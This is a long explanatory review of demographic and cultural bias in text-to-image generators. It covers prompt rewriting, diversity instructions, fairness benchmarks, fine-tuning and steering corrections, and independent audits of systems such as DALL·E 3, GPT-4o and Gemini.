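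The retrieval results probably overstate how well the method works. Wan and colleagues found the Wikipedia passages with the same kind of queries they had used to build the answer key, so a mistake in the source could appear in both and count as correct. They tested the method only on DALL·E 3 because Stable Diffusion produced distorted pictures when given such long prompts. Every prompt in the benchmark is historical, so the results don't show whether a system using this method would still draw a varied set of doctors.

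### Testing open and fixed prompts together

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, filled that gap with a benchmark called DivBench. It has 20 prompts that leave race and gender open, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "Maasai person". They generated 100 images per prompt with each of nine models and calculated two scores:

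precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that could correctly appear

If a model draws both male and female popes, its recall for gender is 1 but its precision is 1/2, and low precision indicates overcorrection. If it draws only male farmers, its precision is 1 but its recall is 1/2, and low recall indicates erasure.

Almost all the models had high precision and much lower recall. By 2025, then, leaving out people who belonged in an image was a more common failure on this test than inserting people who did not. Adobe Firefly was the exception. It inserted the wrong people more often than the other models, but it also had the highest recall and the highest combined score.

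Friedrich and colleagues then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One steered images toward a random gender or race regardless of the prompt, which resembles what OpenAI appears to have done in 2022. It increased variety but also produced people of the wrong gender or race for prompts like "pope". Another used the language model Llama 3 to repeatedly complete a sentence about the person's face, then took a majority vote to determine which traits the prompt left open and rewrote the prompt to match. This version had the highest precision and recall of all the methods compared, including the uncorrected model and Firefly.

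That is the best evidence against a general trade-off between variety and accuracy, but the benchmark is small and some of its labels are debatable. For example, it assigns a race to "Roman legionary", although Rome recruited soldiers from North Africa and the Middle East as well as Europe. It also lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, presumably by mistake. Some of its subjects, such as popes and Maasai people, are easier for a language model to judge than the participants in an obscure event of 1790.

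*FairImagen* (2025) tests a method that changes the numerical form of a prompt rather than its words, and reports results for "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". Spreading gendered prompts evenly over the images added some women to these roles, while the new method kept them mostly male. But the new method also did less to balance gender in ordinary occupations, scoring 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.73 for the gendered prompts. It may have kept the three roles mostly male because it is a weaker correction, rather than because it can distinguish them from ordinary occupations.

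### History without a diversity instruction

Removing the diversity instruction doesn't make historical pictures accurate. For *Synthetic History* (2025), De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used three open models to generate 30,000 images from prompts that didn't ask for diversity, such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". The models generally showed too many white people, though less so in images of the 21st century. They also showed unexpectedly many non-white people in scenes of religion and farming. One model, FLUX.1, showed too many men even in cooking scenes, but too many women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries.

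No census recorded who listened to music in the 1700s, so "too many" here means more than GPT-4o estimated. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared GPT-4o's estimates with historical data on education, farming and work, the average error was under 5 points. That check used continents instead of races and went back only to the nineteenth century, so the estimates for earlier periods are little more than informed guesses.

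The same models also drew objects from the wrong period. Software that agreed with human judges 75 percent of the time detected such objects in about a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's nineteenth-century images. Headphones appeared in images of the eighteenth century. An image model that associates listening to music with headphones, whatever the date, is also likely to draw whichever people usually appear with an activity.

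### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy and variety do conflict when a question has a single correct answer. If a share a of a model's answers are correct and there are k possible groups, the highest possible variety, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, is

− [(1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (k − 1)) + a × log a] / log k

With four racial groups, a model that is always right has a variety score of 0. A model that is right 70 percent of the time can score at most 0.68. To score 1, a model must be right only a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing.

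The proof is sound, but it applies to repeated answers to the same question, and a company has to handle many different prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gets equal numbers of requests for doctors and for the Founding Fathers, and its rule varies race in 60 percent of all pictures. Then 60 percent of the Founding Fathers pictures are wrong, and varying race in more of the doctor pictures makes equally many more of the Founders pictures wrong. If a language model could tell the two kinds of request apart 95 percent of the time, the rule would vary race in 95 percent of the doctor pictures and make only 5 percent of the Founders pictures wrong. Most of the measured loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from not limiting the rule to the prompts where it belongs, and the DivBench results support this.

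Accuracy also depends on whether the system has the relevant facts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the image models did little better than chance when a prompt required a fact about US statistics, such as which group has the highest unemployment. DALL·E 3 did best, scoring 58 percent on gender and 30 percent on race, where guessing would score 50 and 25. The language model GPT-4o answered 96 percent of the gender questions correctly but only 55 percent of those about race. A rewriter that relies on a language model's memory could correctly identify a prompt as having a factual answer and still supply the wrong one.

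Limiting a diversity instruction to suitable prompts also doesn't specify what mix of people the images should show. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested diversity prompts on occupations, where variety is appropriate. In two image models, the prompts replaced one narrow default with another. Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often showed few or no white people in an occupation, and DALL·E 3 made every CEO and software engineer a woman.

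The simplest way to limit a diversity instruction would be to turn it off for historical prompts. That would fix images of the Founding Fathers, but the average race entry in Wan and colleagues' benchmark involved more than two racial groups, and DALL·E 3 left some of them out even without a diversity instruction. To include them, a system needs information about which groups were present.

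## How prompt rewriting adds stereotypes of its own

Even if a company turns off its diversity instruction for historical prompts, or removes it altogether, its rewriter can still add details the user never mentioned. To turn "a lawyer in Finland" into a detailed scene, the rewriter has to invent the clothes, the street and the weather. In one test, an OpenAI rewriter added snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag behind the lawyer. DALL·E 3's rewriter placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala nearby, and described a person "doing sports in Egypt" as running past the pyramids.

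Any one of these pictures could be accurate, and none of these details concerns race or gender. The problem is repetition, because a system that puts pyramids in pictures of Egypt whatever their subject reduces the country to a stereotype. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected these examples while measuring how often this happens.

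### Scoring how a rewriter treats a place

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, 20 in each of 14 subject areas such as housing, politics and religion. Each description has an English version that names no place and 31 versions that each name a place in a language people use there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The benchmark, WORLDVIEW, contains 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers sent these prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, which all return the rewritten prompt to developers.

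The markedness score measures how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates

markedness = 1 − cos(b, c)

where b is the list for the version without a place and c is the list for the version with one. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for "a living room", (0.8, 0.6) for one in the US and (0.6, 0.8) for one in Finland. The cosines would be 0.8 and 0.6, so the US would score 0.2 and Finland 0.4.

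The US had the lowest average markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the UK at 0.24 to 0.35. Rewritten prompts that named no place were therefore closest to those about the US. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 for DALL·E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. The versions without a place were all in English, so most countries' scores reflect language as well as place. But language can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany had the third-lowest score with prompts in German.

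High markedness isn't a fault in itself, since a Finnish wedding should look different from an American one. The flattening score is meant to detect whether a rewriter uses the same few ideas for everything in a country. It averages two shares:

prevalence = distinctive words / all different words inserted for that place

spread = prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words / all prompts

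flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

A word is distinctive if the rewriter often inserts it for one place but rarely for the others. Suppose a rewriter inserts 1,000 different words for an invented country and 200 of them are distinctive, so prevalence is 20 percent. If at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, spread is 90 percent. Flattening is the average of the two, 0.55. If only 84 prompts contained any of the top ten, spread would be 30 percent and flattening would be 0.25.

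Finland scored 0.55 for GPT-Image with prompts in Swedish, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages. Distinctive words made up only 15 to 22 percent of the vocabulary for these countries, but the top ten appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. Comparisons between countries are rough because several Arabic-speaking places share words such as "palm", so those words count as less distinctive for each of them.

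The table shows some of the ten most distinctive words for five places, with Switzerland represented by its German prompts.

| Place | In all three systems' top ten | In one or two |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | snow, winter, pine, forest | birch, lake |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, snow, meadow | fondue, chocolate, edelweiss |
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, desert | sphinx, papyrus, pharaonic |
| Mexico | papel picado (cut-paper banners), tacos, colonial | sombrero, mariachi, cactus |
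| US | suburban | skyscraper, eagle, baseball |

The American words are clichés too, but the rewriters used them in a smaller share of prompts, while snow appeared in Finnish scenes of advertising and politics. Urman and colleagues decided which words were stereotypes without asking people in each country, so their counts of how often words appeared are firmer evidence than their labeling of those words as stereotypes.

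### The same prompts with and without rewriting

An image model might draw kangaroos for every Australian prompt even if no rewriter mentioned them. To separate the image model's stereotypes from the rewriter's, Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two models that don't rewrite text, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 Dev. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, then described the images. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained a given word.

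| Place and word | Image model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "jack" (as in Union Jack) | FLUX.2 | 11.7 | 39.8 |
| UK, "jack" | SDXL | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| Australia, "desert" | FLUX.2 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Australia, "desert" | SDXL | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| US, "suburban" | FLUX.2 | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| India, "kurta" (a long shirt) | FLUX.2 | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| India, "unpaved" | SDXL | 6.7 | 0.0 |

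Because the image model and its settings were the same for both prompts, this is good evidence that rewriting caused the differences. Rewriting also arguably removed a stereotype of poverty from SDXL's pictures of India, where unpaved roads disappeared. India was the only place for which the image models produced many cultural clichés, such as bindis and dhotis, from the original prompts, so rewriting added to an existing tendency there.

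Urman and colleagues also calculated flattening scores for these images. Each score is an average of two shares, so none should exceed 1, but several do, and one is 1.29. The word counts are therefore more reliable.

This causal test covered only four English-speaking countries: the US, the UK, Australia and India. It also used a single rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI language model that the researchers chose themselves. The test didn't include Finland and Egypt, which supply some of the most striking words.

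A small test on Switzerland compared prompts translated into German, French or Italian with English prompts ending in "in Switzerland", and with rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting added things like fondue and lederhosen, while translation mostly added things unrelated to Swiss culture, such as billboards and stovetops. Lederhosen are Bavarian and Austrian, so the rewriter seems to have added another country's stereotype.

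None of these tests shows what instructions the companies gave their rewriters. In January 2025, DALL·E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle-Eastern. That looks like the result of a diversity instruction, even though OpenAI had removed the one in ChatGPT's system prompt a year earlier. The same rewriter added the pyramids and the koala, so it evidently still stereotyped places while varying people's race.

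### Rewriters told only to add detail

Two open image generators, SANA and Qwen-Image, are easier to interpret because their instructions are published. SANA's system prompt calls for specifics about "colors, shapes, sizes, textures, and spatial relationships", and one of its examples turns "a cat sleeping" into a fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill. Qwen-Image's system prompt is similar. Neither specifies anyone's race or gender. In both products, a language model processes the instruction together with the user's prompt, and its internal representation of the two guides the image model without needing any rewritten text.

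In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues compared eight generators, four of which use a language model in this way. Their benchmark, CompBias, has 1,024 prompts, 256 at each of four levels of detail. The first level names an occupation, such as "a civil engineer". The second adds one trait ("female civil engineer"), and the third adds an activity ("a female civil engineer is designing a system"). For the fourth, a separate language model expanded the occupation alone into a long description.

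Asking for more detail can be enough to add demographic traits to a prompt. In the expanded prompts, a credit analyst became "a young woman in her late twenties", a home health aide became a woman in her late 40s, and an agricultural scientist became a middle-aged man with a beard and glasses.

Park and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and had a vision-language model judge each person's gender, age, ethnicity and body type. For each trait, the bias score is

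bias = |p − u| / √(1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of groups, p lists their shares among the ten images, u lists equal shares, and the bars mean straight-line distance. The score is 0 for equal shares and 1 if everyone belongs to one group. For two genders it is simply the gap between their shares, so nine men and one woman score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Even a perfectly fair generator would average about 0.25 for gender, because ten random draws rarely split five and five.

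The table shows the average scores that a model called InternVL3 gave six of the generators. Of these, only SANA and Qwen-Image use a language model.

| | Occupation | With a trait | With a trait and activity | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 |
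| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

SANA and Qwen-Image have the highest averages here, but the ranking depends partly on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.886, above SANA's 0.859. The generators also differ in their training data and design, so their scores can't show that the language model caused the difference.

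Expanded prompts produced the highest score for all six generators, partly because the test used only one expanded prompt per occupation and had each generator draw it ten times. If that prompt describes the credit analyst as a young woman, all ten pictures will probably show one. A product that rewrites every request afresh might describe a man the next time, but the test doesn't measure that variation. Even a rewriter that followed a diversity instruction perfectly would score very badly if each prompt described one specific person.

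### Why naming one trait narrows the others

In five of the six generators, adding a trait such as "female" to the prompt increased the average bias score. The benchmark doesn't score the trait named in the prompt, so the increase comes from the other traits. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that naming a trait amplifies the model's biases. They may be right, but the way the average is calculated can produce the same pattern without any change in the model.

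Suppose that for "a civil engineer" a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and that all the men are white and all the women East Asian. With seven possible ethnic groups, the bias score for ethnicity is about 0.65. For "a female civil engineer", every picture shows an East Asian woman and the score is 1. The model links gender and ethnicity under both prompts, but the mix of men and women partly hides the link under the first. In general, a mixture of two groups can't be further from equal ethnic shares than the groups are on average.

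DALL·E 2's "female announcers" were mostly East Asian, which shows that gender can be linked to ethnicity in a model's output. Such links are a problem for any correction that controls one trait at a time. A rewriter that adds "female" to half of its prompts for engineers will get more women, but they may all be from one ethnic group or age group.

### Removing or replacing the system prompt

The paper calls system prompts a primary driver of bias, and Park and colleagues tested this by removing them. They then asked the language models whether "he" or "she" sounded more natural with each occupation. Of the occupations that had leaned male, 27 percent became neutral, as did 36 percent of those that had leaned female. The images, however, hardly changed (see the middle column of the table).

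| | Default system prompt | No system prompt | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA, all traits | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |
| SANA, gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-Image, all traits | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| Qwen-Image, gender | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |

SANA's gender score even rose slightly. The default instructions therefore explain very little of the bias in these images, most of which must come from what the language and image models learned in training. This doesn't contradict the evidence from WORLDVIEW, which concerned rewriters that produce new text. Unlike an instruction to describe textures, a rewriter that writes "Union Jack" gives the image model an explicit request to follow.

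The last column shows FairPro, the remedy Park and colleagues propose. Before each image, the generator's own language model identifies stereotypes the user's prompt might trigger and writes a new system prompt to avoid them. For "an accountant", it identified the common image of accountants as male and middle-aged or older, then wrote a system prompt specifying a person of "various genders, ages, racial and ethnic backgrounds". This step takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5 percent to Qwen-Image's total time and 23 percent to SANA's.

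FairPro lowered the average score for every trait in both generators, but the images remained far from balanced. For a typical prompt, about 95 percent of SANA's images showed the same gender (a gender score of 0.906), and FairPro reduced that to about 89 percent. For Qwen-Image, the share fell from 96 to 91 percent. SANA's images also matched the prompts slightly less well with FairPro.

Park and colleagues also asked the language models for a fair system prompt without showing them the user's request or telling them to look for stereotypes. On the occupation prompts, this generic request raised bias scores slightly compared with no request for fairness, from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA and from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image. A request written for the particular prompt did reduce bias.

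FairPro still tells the language model to promote "fairness, diversity, and inclusivity" whatever the user has asked for. The language model might recognize that the race and gender of the Founding Fathers should not vary, but the CompBias benchmark doesn't test this because all its prompts concern modern occupations.

### Equal shares as a target

CompBias treats equal shares as ideal for every trait. In a perfect set of pictures, one-seventh of accountants would be Pacific Islander, one-seventh Native American, one-third old, and one-quarter overweight. If 80 percent of an occupation's workers were women, a generator that matched the workforce would get a gender score of 0.6. The score doesn't show whether a skew is accurate or a stereotype. It is still useful for detecting sameness, because a generator that shows one gender in 95 percent of pictures is too uniform for most occupations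 under almost any target.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that a system should state its target openly so that people can dispute it. In their method, the user chooses equal shares, figures for a country or the world, or a custom mix. A language model can look up the figures and cite its sources. For doctors, it returned 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other. The system then requests images in those proportions and measures the remaining error as

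error = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is a group's share of the images and qᵢ is its share in the chosen target. This resembles the CompBias score, except that the user can replace the equal shares with something else. Nizam and Davis calculate it for skin tone rather than race, because race can't be read reliably from a picture. That makes targets based on race hard to check, since no fixed skin tone corresponds to "Asian" or "Black". The language model may also supply the wrong figures, as GPT-4o often did for race in Huang and colleagues' tests.

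Different language models set different targets when the choice is left to them. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models rewrote prompts to avoid bias. ChatGPT made half of the couples same-sex, while Claude's prompts aimed for maximum variety in ethnicity and age. For a ballet dancer, Claude and Llama included a prosthetic leg, while Mistral left disability out. FairPro also leaves the choice of target to the language model, so two generators using it could apply different standards of fairness.

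Even with an agreed target, someone would have to decide how close to it a result must be. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found that studies commonly measure the distance from an ideal without setting a limit for an acceptable result. This is also true of FairPro's scores. SANA's 0.790 is better than 0.876, but the benchmark sets no threshold for what is good enough to release.

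### When the image model ignores or completes the prompt

A rewritten prompt affects the picture only as far as the image model follows it. Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, compared 430 DALL·E 3 pictures of museum curators and women in cultural jobs with the prompts ChatGPT-4o had written for them. DALL·E 3 got 111 of 710 specified attributes wrong, or 15.6 percent.

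That figure measures how well DALL·E 3 followed ChatGPT's text, which may have differed from what the user wanted. It covers age, hair, clothing, glasses, name tags and clipboards, but not race or gender. Age and clothing produced the most errors and were the hardest to score. ChatGPT-4o judged the ages, and the published counts for the curators' ages don't add up. Many of the clothing errors seem to be blazers that DALL·E 3 drew as part of a suit. Without age and clothing, the error rate falls to about 8 percent.

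Spennemann (2025) found in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?* that DALL·E 3 drew the wrong gender in 5 of 79 pictures where ChatGPT had specified one. Naik found a similar rate, 5 percent, for DALL·E 2 when prompts for an occupation stated a gender. Failure to follow the prompt is therefore a real but fairly small source of error in pictures of one person whose gender is stated.

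DALL·E 3's choices mattered more when the prompt didn't specify a gender. In the same study of 680 pictures of librarians and curators, ChatGPT gave no indication of gender in 412 prompts, and DALL·E 3 drew a man for 308 of them, or 75 percent. When ChatGPT mentioned a blazer without stating a gender, 99 of 104 pictures showed men. The image model apparently treated the blazer as a sign of gender. Some of the difference could come from the jobs, since blazers may have been more common in prompts about curators. Still, the result shows how a rewriter could skew who appears in a picture without mentioning any demographic trait.

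ChatGPT's prompts in that study never mentioned ethnicity, and all but 7 of the 680 people looked white. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found very different results with the developer interface to DALL·E 3, which rewrote "A Doctor" as a description of a South Asian woman. When told not to modify the prompt, it described a Middle Eastern man. Women outnumbered men in 28 of the 30 occupations tested and made up 78 percent of CEOs.

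The two studies used different prompts, so they are only loosely comparable. But both used DALL·E 3, and the differences between the rewritten prompts it received match the differences in the pictures. Nearly everyone was white when the rewriter left out ethnicity. When it specified a person's gender and descent, a new default replaced the old one, and most of the surgeons, pilots and CEOs were women.

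## Controls inside the model, and what newer systems produce

A company can also change who appears in its pictures without adding words to the prompt. It can fine-tune the image model, training it further until its pictures match a chosen mix of people, or it can steer the removal of noise as each picture forms. Neither method requires a rewriter to invent scenery and clothes. But the company still has to choose a target mix and find a way to avoid applying it to historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

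### Fine-tuning toward a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward a mix that the person training the model can choose. To balance gender, they repeated these steps 10,000 times:

1. The model draws 24 pictures for a prompt that names an occupation.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's.
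3. Software considers random sets of 24 labels drawn from the target, such as half "woman" and half "man". It matches each set to the pictures with as little change as possible, so the "woman" labels go to the faces that already look most like women.
4. If a picture gets the same label at least 80 percent of the time, training pushes the model to make the picture fit that label.

With an equal target, the ten faces that look most like women get the label "woman", the ten that look most like men get "man", and the four in between get no label. If 20 of the 24 pictures showed men, six of those men would be labeled "woman", and the model would learn mainly from those six.

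The penalty for missing the target is

alignment loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(label | picture)

where N is the number of pictures, p is the classifier's probability for the assigned label, and the sum covers only the labeled pictures. A picture labeled "woman" adds a lot to the loss if the classifier gives it a 2 percent chance of showing a woman, and very little at 90 percent.

This loss alone would reward any change that fools the classifier. Shen and colleagues therefore added penalties for faces that don't resemble real photographs and for images that differ too much from what the original model generates from the same noise.

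The training loss depends on the finished picture, which the model makes in about 20 steps, each building on the one before. When Shen and colleagues calculated exactly how a change to the model would affect the result, the effects multiplied from step to step until the calculation was useless for training, so they used an approximation that ignores how one step affects the next.

They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The bias score is the gap between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. It ranges from 0 to 1 for gender and from 0 to 0.5 for race, which they divided into four broad groups. "Older" means about 40 or above.

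| Target | Gender bias | Race bias | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20.2% |
| Equal gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | not reported |
| Equal race | 0.74 | 0.12 | not reported |
| Equal gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 14.7% |
| Equal gender and race, 25% older | 0.15 | 0.09 | 24.8% |

A gender score of 0.67 means that one gender outnumbered the other by about five to one for a typical prompt, and a score of 0.16 means a split of 58 to 42. Even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10, because 60 random draws rarely split exactly in half. Training for both traits therefore came close to its target.

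Balancing gender and race also cut the share of older people from 20.2 to 14.7 percent as a side effect, and the share recovered only when Shen and colleagues gave age its own target. They applied that target within each combination of gender and race, because the model could otherwise have met it by drawing young white women and old Black men. Other traits, such as disability, could shift in the same way without anyone noticing.

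The method doesn't determine what the target should be. The age target applied to every occupation, including senators, whom the original model had always drawn as old. Almost all US senators are over 40, so a model that met the target for this prompt would overcorrect, drawing three quarters of them too young, even though the training had worked as intended.

It is also hard to predict which other prompts fine-tuning will affect. For more elaborate prompts taken from real captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. A request for a painting of a woman still produced women, and more of them were Asian than before, but no more were Black or Indian. Shen and colleagues did not test prompts like "the Founding Fathers", and the loss does not distinguish them from prompts like "a geologist".

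They recommend fine-tuning the part of the model that processes the prompt. Fine-tuning the part that generates the image also reduced measured bias, but it sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labeled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. An evaluation based only on classifiers would count those faces as successes.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a reward instead of labels. The reward depends on how many groups appear at least once in a set of k pictures. If a group makes up a share q of the model's output, its chance of appearing is

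1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose k is 4. Raising a group's share from 2 to 12 percent increases its chance of appearing from 8 to 40 percent. Taking those ten points from a group with an 80 percent share leaves that group's chance of appearing above 99 percent. The reward therefore favors rare groups until all shares are equal, and Onoda and colleagues prove that equal shares are the only optimum when every group has the same weight. A company that wanted to match the demographics of a national workforce would have to change the reward.

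The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score for race from 0.49 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. Onoda and colleagues measured this with software they had not used in training. Image quality did not decline. The test prompts were occupations, as they were for Shen and colleagues' method, so the result is evidence that the method reduces erasure but provides little evidence about distortion.

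### Steering a picture as it forms

Steering leaves the trained model unchanged. *FairImagen*, the method that kept popes mostly male, edits the numbers that represent the prompt. It compares prompts that name different groups, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", to find which directions in those numbers separate the groups. It then removes these directions from a new prompt's numbers and adds a random amount back so that the faces don't all come out androgynous.

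In *FairImagen*'s own tests, this raised the balance score for gender from 0.17 to 0.56 and for race from 0.19 to 0.39, with a small loss of image quality. Adding "Please avoid gender bias" to the prompt raised the gender score only to 0.29. But FairImagen's benefits may depend heavily on the setup. When Onoda and colleagues tested it with other classifiers, its race score rose by only 0.02 to 0.03, and the match between picture and prompt dropped by almost a third.

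*Fair Diffusion* instead steers the image toward a trait such as "female" or "male" as the model removes noise. Friedrich and colleagues used it for the random steering that got prompts like "pope" wrong, but they also tried a version that steered only the traits a language model had identified as left open by the prompt. This avoided most of the wrong insertions and still produced much more variety than the uncorrected model, although rewriting the prompt based on the same classifications worked better. Limiting the correction to traits the prompt leaves open therefore seems to matter more than whether the correction happens in the text or in the image model.

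Steering can also push generation away from a biased version of a concept. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, do this by avoiding the regions of the model's internal space that they associate with that version. Two people inspected 1,200 images and found more variety in gender, ethnicity and age. The test covered only nurses, firefighters and CEOs, which are jobs that people of any race or gender can hold.

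*DebiasPI* (2025) describes a loop in which the user sets the desired mix of groups, and the software keeps count and repeatedly requests whichever groups are still underrepresented. Balancing race this way also improved gender balance but made skin tones less varied.

### Better examples, or asking the user

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-4o's image generator. In March 2025 it planned to include "more diverse examples" in post-training, the stage after a model's main training. Examples can teach a model to vary the race and gender of doctors but not of popes, without anyone writing a rule. But the intended mix of people, and when to apply it, are then only implicit in the examples, which makes them harder to inspect than a sentence in a system prompt. OpenAI did not describe the mix it intended to use.

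The user often knows what the picture should show, so a chatbot could ask. One question would be enough for a single portrait of a doctor, though most people would probably find it tiresome to answer one every time. *T-DIG* lets users name the traits they want varied, including gender and ethnicity. Its developers warn that people could use this to request stereotyped pictures, and the method adds no safety filter of its own.

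A chatbot could also remember earlier answers. OpenAI points to ChatGPT's personalization settings as one way to control its defaults. Remembering answers would suit a teacher in Lagos who always wants Nigerian classrooms, but it can't help new users. It would also be a mistake to infer a user's race from past conversations and assume that they want every doctor to share it.

### Both errors in the same system

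OpenAI's March 2025 report on GPT-4o's image generator is unusual because it measures both a lack of variety and variety where it doesn't belong. The table shows the main results.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in prompts for one person | 90% | 67% |
| Men, in prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, in prompts for groups | 81% | 64% |
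| Expected traits shown, in prompts with a fixed answer | 92% | 97% |

DALL·E 3 made both errors. It drew white people nine times out of ten when race was open, and it got about 8 percent of the fixed cases wrong. Adding variety everywhere to correct the first error would probably have made the second worse. GPT-4o did better on both, which is further evidence that reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other.

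The gains were uneven. The share of Black people rose from 0 to 19 percent, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7 to 2 percent. The shares of Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin stayed at 0.

OpenAI says GPT-4o "saturates" the test of fixed prompts, meaning the test can measure little further improvement. That may be because the test is easy. It includes only subjects for which OpenAI expects no variation, such as the Founding Fathers, and so leaves out events where several groups took part in unequal numbers. Another prompt is "A stereotypical Indian person", for which a high score means the model drew what OpenAI expected such a person to look like. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, so it is unclear how precise the 5-point improvement is.

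### What the entropy scores suggest

OpenAI also reports normalized Shannon entropy, the measure of spread that runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares:

normalized entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is each group's share and K is the number of groups. For GPT-4o's 79 percent men and 21 percent women, it is

−(0.79 × log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21) / log₂ 2 ≈ 0.74

OpenAI's figure is 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy separately for each prompt and then averaged the results. That would mean most prompts were far more one-sided than the overall split of 79 to 21. OpenAI does not explain the calculation, but its other figures fit this interpretation. The table compares OpenAI's scores with the entropy of the pooled shares.

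| | Calculated from pooled shares | Published |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, gender, one person | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, gender, one person | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, race, one person | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, gender, groups | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Every prompt for a group produced both men and women over 20 attempts, and the two numbers are nearly equal. They differ most for the gender of one person, where 54 percent of GPT-4o's prompts produced the same gender all 20 times. Those prompts have an entropy of 0, so the other 46 percent must average about 0.27 / 0.46 ≈ 0.59, which corresponds to about 17 people of one gender and 3 of the other.

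A user who asked GPT-4o for one occupation 20 times would therefore typically have seen either a single gender or a few exceptions.

### Independent audits of newer systems

OpenAI's later system cards omit these figures, so the evidence on newer systems comes mostly from outsiders. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a researcher at the University of Bologna used four nearly synonymous prompts to generate 3,200 images with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana). The table shows the percentage that software classified as men.

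| Prompt (followed by "photorealistic") | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |

The two products had opposite defaults for gender, and OpenAI's also depended heavily on the choice of word. Their results for race were almost identical. The software classified 97 percent of the people in OpenAI's images as white and 96 percent of those in Google's, and it classified none of Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. Almost two years after users complained that Gemini would not show white people, a newer Google model showed white people almost exclusively. Such software makes mistakes with race, but it would have to misclassify a great many faces for the images to be racially varied.

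These results don't show that OpenAI's newer model was worse than GPT-4o, which depicted 67 percent of individuals as white. OpenAI's tests included occupations and moods, while the audit used prompts for just a person and ran them through the developer interface.

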